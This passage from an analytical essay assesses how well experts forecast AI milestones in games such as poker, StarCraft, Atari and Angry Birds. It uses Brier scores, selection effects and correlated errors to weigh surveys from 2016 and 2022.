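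The program that beat the Meijin in 2017 may have been able to do so years earlier. This matters for scoring forecasts because a match doesn't show when a program first became strong enough to win.

### Poker, StarCraft and Atari

The forecast that AI would beat the best poker players in 2019 was right by the usual reading, since Pluribus beat elite professionals at six-player tables that year. If Libratus's 2017 win in the two-player game counts, the forecast was two years too late.

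Readers who commented on Grace's 2020 post raised stricter objections. One was that winning the World Series mostly means winning in person at tables of nine or ten people. Another was that the programs don't adjust to weak opponents. If somebody plays 95% of their hands, a professional will change strategy to win more money from that person, but the program will not. A program could therefore beat professionals and still earn less than they do from a field that includes many amateurs. These objections matter more if the milestone means having the best chance of winning the tournament than if it means playing as well as people who have won it, which is how Alexander's judges read it.

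For StarCraft, AlphaStar's 5–0 win over MaNa in December 2018 came well before the forecast date of 2021. (The median answer was five years, but Alexander's table gives 2020.) Korzekwa does not take the win as proof that AlphaStar was the stronger player. Levermore first counted the milestone as met, but changed his mind after Alexander objected. One reason was that AlphaStar won only two out of three games against Serral, one of the best players in the world, even though Serral played under heavy restrictions. AlphaStar also fails the strict reading for a second reason, because it received data from the game's software instead of a video of the screen.

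Agent57's Atari result in 2020 is the biggest surprise if we count it as completing the task. The median respondent gave a 10% chance of success by 2021 and a 50% chance by 2026. Grace judged that the task was probably feasible by April 2020. Neither Alexander nor Levermore counted the task as completed in 2023. They may have taken "all Atari games" literally, or wanted the AI compared with a stronger human player than a tester with two hours' practice.

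The other Atari milestone allows only 20 minutes of training play. In 2021 a program called EfficientZero scored slightly above the human tester on the median game in a set of 26, after two hours of play. That was six times the permitted practice, but the tester was harder to beat than the novices in the milestone. The result doesn't show whether the milestone had been met, though it suggests that the forecast of 2021 was not absurd.

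### Why Angry Birds took longer

Grace (2017) reported that respondents rated Angry Birds the easiest of the 32 tasks, with a 90% chance of success within six or ten years, depending on how the question was asked. The results of the annual Angry Birds competition are a fairly good record of what happened next.

Entrants in the AIBIRDS competition write programs that must solve Angry Birds levels they haven't seen before (*The 2017 AIBIRDS Competition*, 2018). In 2017 humans remained undefeated, and a computer scientist, Sebastian Rudolph, had the best score among them (TU Dresden, *Sebastian Rudolph wins Angry Birds competition at AI conference*). AI did not overtake humans in 2019 either, though the organisers had asked that July whether this could be the year (Renz, Ge and colleagues, *AI meets Angry Birds*, 2019). The team that won the contest for programs said that beating human champions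 would still take some time (University of Bamberg, *BamBirds win AI Birds Challenge!*). Alexander still listed the game as unconquered in June 2023, after the date by which the median respondent had expected a 90% chance of success.

Respondents may have judged Angry Birds by how easy it seems to humans, who are good at guessing what will happen when a tower collapses. A chess program can calculate exactly which position each move will produce. *AIBIRDS*, a description of the Angry Birds competition, explains that a program playing this game first has to predict the physical result of a shot, often without all the relevant quantities, and that there may be infinitely many possible shots.

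They may also have been right about feasibility. The team that won in 2019 came from a university, so the contest doesn't show what a leading laboratory could have done in a year. Grace also noted that the contest's website cited the survey as pressure to do better. A forecast that encourages people to work on a task may help make itself true, although this one apparently did not.

### Three assessments of the 2016 survey

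In 2020 Grace compared the 2016 forecasts with later events, looking mainly at Atari games, and advised waiting for more results before concluding much from them. In 2023 Levermore and Alexander each assessed the forecasts for all 32 milestones.

Levermore calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. For each milestone he took the median respondent's probability after five and a half years, rounded down to 10%, 50% or 90%, with anything below 10% counted as 10%. The experts scored 0.21. They would have scored 0.26 if they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected every milestone 1.5 times sooner. He concluded that they had done fairly well, though he thought AI had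 progressed faster than they expected in text and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics.

He also randomly swapped the forecasts between milestones and got a worse score, 0.31, which suggests that the experts had some idea of which tasks were easier. But he reports only one random arrangement, and it scored worse than the average over all possible arrangements, which is about 0.27 with the same rounding. The experts' 0.21 is still better than that average, but by a smaller margin.

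Alexander judged the 2016 answers similarly. He counted six milestones that the experts had expected too early and six too late, and found that only Angry Birds had missed its 90% date. His opinion changed when he looked at the 2022 edition. Its respondents expected a poker win in 2027, eight years after Pluribus, and gave dates several years away for tasks that ChatGPT achieved within three months. In a comment on Levermore's post, he suggested that the 2016 experts "only did okay last time by luck/coincidence".

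Levermore and Alexander largely agree about the first survey but disagree about what its success means. Their assessments are not fully independent, since each commented on the other's verdicts. Several verdicts were also close calls, and some affect the Brier score more than others. Changing StarCraft from met to unmet had no effect, because the median forecast was 50% and the squared error was 0.25 either way. When Levermore revised his post, the score rose from 0.19 to 0.21 entirely because he changed another milestone, explaining a program's moves in a game, to met. If he had also accepted Grace's verdict on Atari, the score would have risen to 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% for every milestone.

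We can apply the same rounding rule to the seven game milestones alone. By early 2023, only the poker milestone had been met on a strict reading. A loose reading adds StarCraft and professional-level Atari.

| Forecasts for the seven games | Brier score, strict | Brier score, loose |
|---|---|---|
| Every date 1.5 times as far away | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| As the median respondents gave them | 0.11 | 0.23 |
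| Every date 1.5 times nearer | 0.19 | 0.31 |

If the milestones are read strictly, the experts' forecasts would have scored better with every date moved later, which supports Levermore's view that AI progressed more slowly at games than forecast. The dates they actually gave score best if the milestones are read loosely. The number of wins shows the same pattern, since the median forecasts imply about 3.3 out of seven after five and a half years, and the actual count was one on the strict reading and three on the loose one. The 3.3 figure assumes straight lines between each milestone's 10%, 50% and 90% dates.

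Even on strict readings, the experts scored better on games (0.11) than on the other 25 tasks (0.24). Their worst errors were on tasks such as writing simple Python code, which they gave a 10% chance and AI then achieved. Each such forecast has a squared error of 0.81, compared with 0.25 for a game that they gave an even chance and that machines had not yet won.

### Do the dates just move back every year?

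Alexander suspects that respondents choose dates partly for how they sound. If so, they should give about the same number of years whenever they are asked, and the forecast date should move a year later for every year that passes. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the median change in forecast date across the 32 milestones was three years, half the six years expected under this theory.

For the seven games, however, the median change in his table was the full six years. The date for Go moved back by 7.5 years, for StarCraft by five and for Angry Birds by four. The date for professional-level Atari moved by only one year, even though Agent57's result had appeared in between.

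A forecaster who thinks AI has the same chance of winning each year will also keep moving the date back, so this doesn't prove that people answered without thinking. Most respondents in 2022 were new, so the change comes from comparing different people's views.

The poker forecast is harder to excuse. The median answer rose from three years to five, even though AI had already beaten the best players. Some respondents may have misread the question, but the simplest explanation is that many machine-learning researchers didn't follow work on poker programs.

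### Scoring only the milestones already reached

Even excellent forecasters look as if they expected progress too late when their forecasts are checked in the most natural way, by listing what machines have achieved and comparing each date with its forecast.

Judging forecasts only by the milestones already reached can make experts seem to have badly underestimated AI, even if they were perfectly calibrated. Suppose they forecast 100 milestones and correctly give each an even chance of being reached within ten years, with the same chance of success every year. After six years, machines will have reached about 34 of them, in 2.8 years on average. All 34 will be ahead of the ten-year forecast, by an average of more than seven years. The comparison leaves out the other 66, many of which will take longer than ten years, because they haven't been reached yet.

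Every median date in the 2022 survey was 2024 or later, so no milestone could have counted as late when Alexander assessed the forecasts in 2023. This affects part of his case against the survey, which was that nine milestones came earlier than respondents expected and none came later or on time.

His stronger argument is that eight of the nine milestones came so early that respondents had given them less than a 10% chance of happening by then. If the forecasts were well calibrated, we would expect at most about three of the 32 milestones to come that early. Selection therefore explains why no milestones came late, but not why so many came extremely early.

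Looking only at failed predictions leads to the opposite error. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, collected predictions of human-level AI and found 15 whose dates had already passed. A prediction made in 1965 could be in that group if its date was 1985, but not if it was 2050. The failed predictions therefore had to be fairly short-term, which makes forecasters look too hopeful.

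Levermore avoids both errors by scoring every milestone, reached or not, at a single date. He leaves out the people who were asked for probabilities, because the earliest date in their question was ten years after the survey. That date passed in mid-2026, so their answers can now be scored too.

The result depends on how many of the open milestones machines have reached since 2023. If the strict verdicts of 2023 still held in mid-2026, forecasts in the fixed-year format, where people gave probabilities, would score 0.27 on the seven games, and forecasts from people who gave years would score 0.46 (lower is better). The fixed-year format would do better in this case because it produced later dates. But if machines had met every game milestone except Angry Birds and Go, the fixed-year forecasts would score 0.31 and the others 0.23. An up-to-date assessment of four games could therefore change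 which form of question gave the better forecasts.

### Are experts too hopeful or too cautious?

Armstrong and Sotala tested the common claim that experts always put AI about 20 years away, using 95 predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) were for a date 16 to 25 years ahead. Armstrong and Sotala call this weak evidence of a preference for that range. Among non-experts, the share was 13 of 33 (39%). The failed predictions showed much the same pattern.

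Their collection consists mostly of public statements, and people who expect AI soon may be more likely to make them. It also appears to count Michie's 1972 survey of 67 people as a single prediction. Most of Michie's respondents expected AI to take 50 years or more, so counting them separately would have made a large difference.

Forecasts about games don't show the same pattern. The chess poll's median was 11 years away and its mean was 16, while the median answers for games in the 2016 survey ranged from three to ten years. Habu's forecast of 19 years falls in the range, but it was one of the better ones. The difference fits Armstrong and Sotala's argument that people forecast better when they get feedback. Chess programmers could see every year how much stronger the programs had become, while nobody working on human-level AI had a comparable contest to measure progress.

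Armstrong and Sotala also tested the idea that experts predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Of 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 gave a date within five years of the forecaster's expected death. They concluded that the idea was wrong.

Another common claim, that people who build the machines are too optimistic, has some support in chess. Berliner, Hsu and Kaufman, who all worked on programs, predicted dates two to five years before Deep Blue's win. But Hyatt, who also built a leading program, predicted too late a date, and his revised forecast was much further off. In shogi, Iida had a better idea of the programs' strength in 2014 than Kimura did. Any bias the builders had was smaller than the error of a player such as Tal, who thought that no computer would ever threaten Kasparov.

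More recent evidence mostly suggests that the forecasts have been too cautious. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the standing panel of AI experts, said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Machine-learning researchers had already made some of their forecasts much earlier by 2019. Zhang and colleagues found that the researchers' forecast for an AI-written bestseller had moved from 2059 to 2034 in three years, possibly because of advances in language models.

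Forecasts for games were not necessarily too cautious. Benchmarks usually measure skills that laboratories are trying hard to improve, whereas few laboratories had much reason to keep working on Angry Birds or StarCraft once language models became more useful. The surveys tried to avoid this difference in effort by asking about feasibility, but assessors can see only what laboratories publish. Progress on games may therefore look slower than forecast partly because researchers turned to other problems.

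### How many tests are there?

The table at the start of this section has nine rows, but the shogi forecast comes from one person, and several milestones were still unsettled when last assessed. On strict readings, only chess, shogi and perhaps poker have a date to compare with the forecast. With so few cases, one disputed match can change whether the forecasts look too early or too late overall.

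The cases are related because AlphaGo, AlphaStar and Agent57 all came from DeepMind and used deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network improves by trial and error. A respondent who correctly judged in 2016 that this method would work well could have been right about StarCraft and both Atari milestones for that reason, and one who misjudged it would probably have been wrong about all three.

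If the errors for *n* games have the same variance and each pair has correlation ρ, their average is only as informative as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent games. For seven games with a correlation of 0.5, this is 1.75. Nobody has measured the correlation, but even at 0.2 the seven games would be worth only about three independent ones.

If laboratories lost interest in games around 2019, the evidence that experts expected game wins too early is weaker, because that change could have delayed several wins at once. If the seven games in the 2016 survey were independent and the median forecasts were well calibrated, the chance of one win or none by early 2023 would be only about 4%, which looks like fairly strong evidence of a bias. If the loss of interest delayed several wins together, that chance would be considerably higher.

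Predicting which games a new method will work on is arguably a real test of expertise, even if several answers depend on that method, because the games differ so much. Poker has hidden cards, Angry Birds requires predicting physical events, and Deep Blue won at chess without any of the learning methods behind AlphaStar. Results also varied between games that shared a method, and programs did well on the Atari benchmark years before anyone reported a win at Angry Birds.

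Another reply is to add more cases by including the survey's other 25 tasks. But most of the successes were in language and code, and by Alexander's count ChatGPT alone met five milestones. A single advance in language models could therefore make experts look too cautious about many tasks at once, just as a loss of interest in games could make them look too hopeful.
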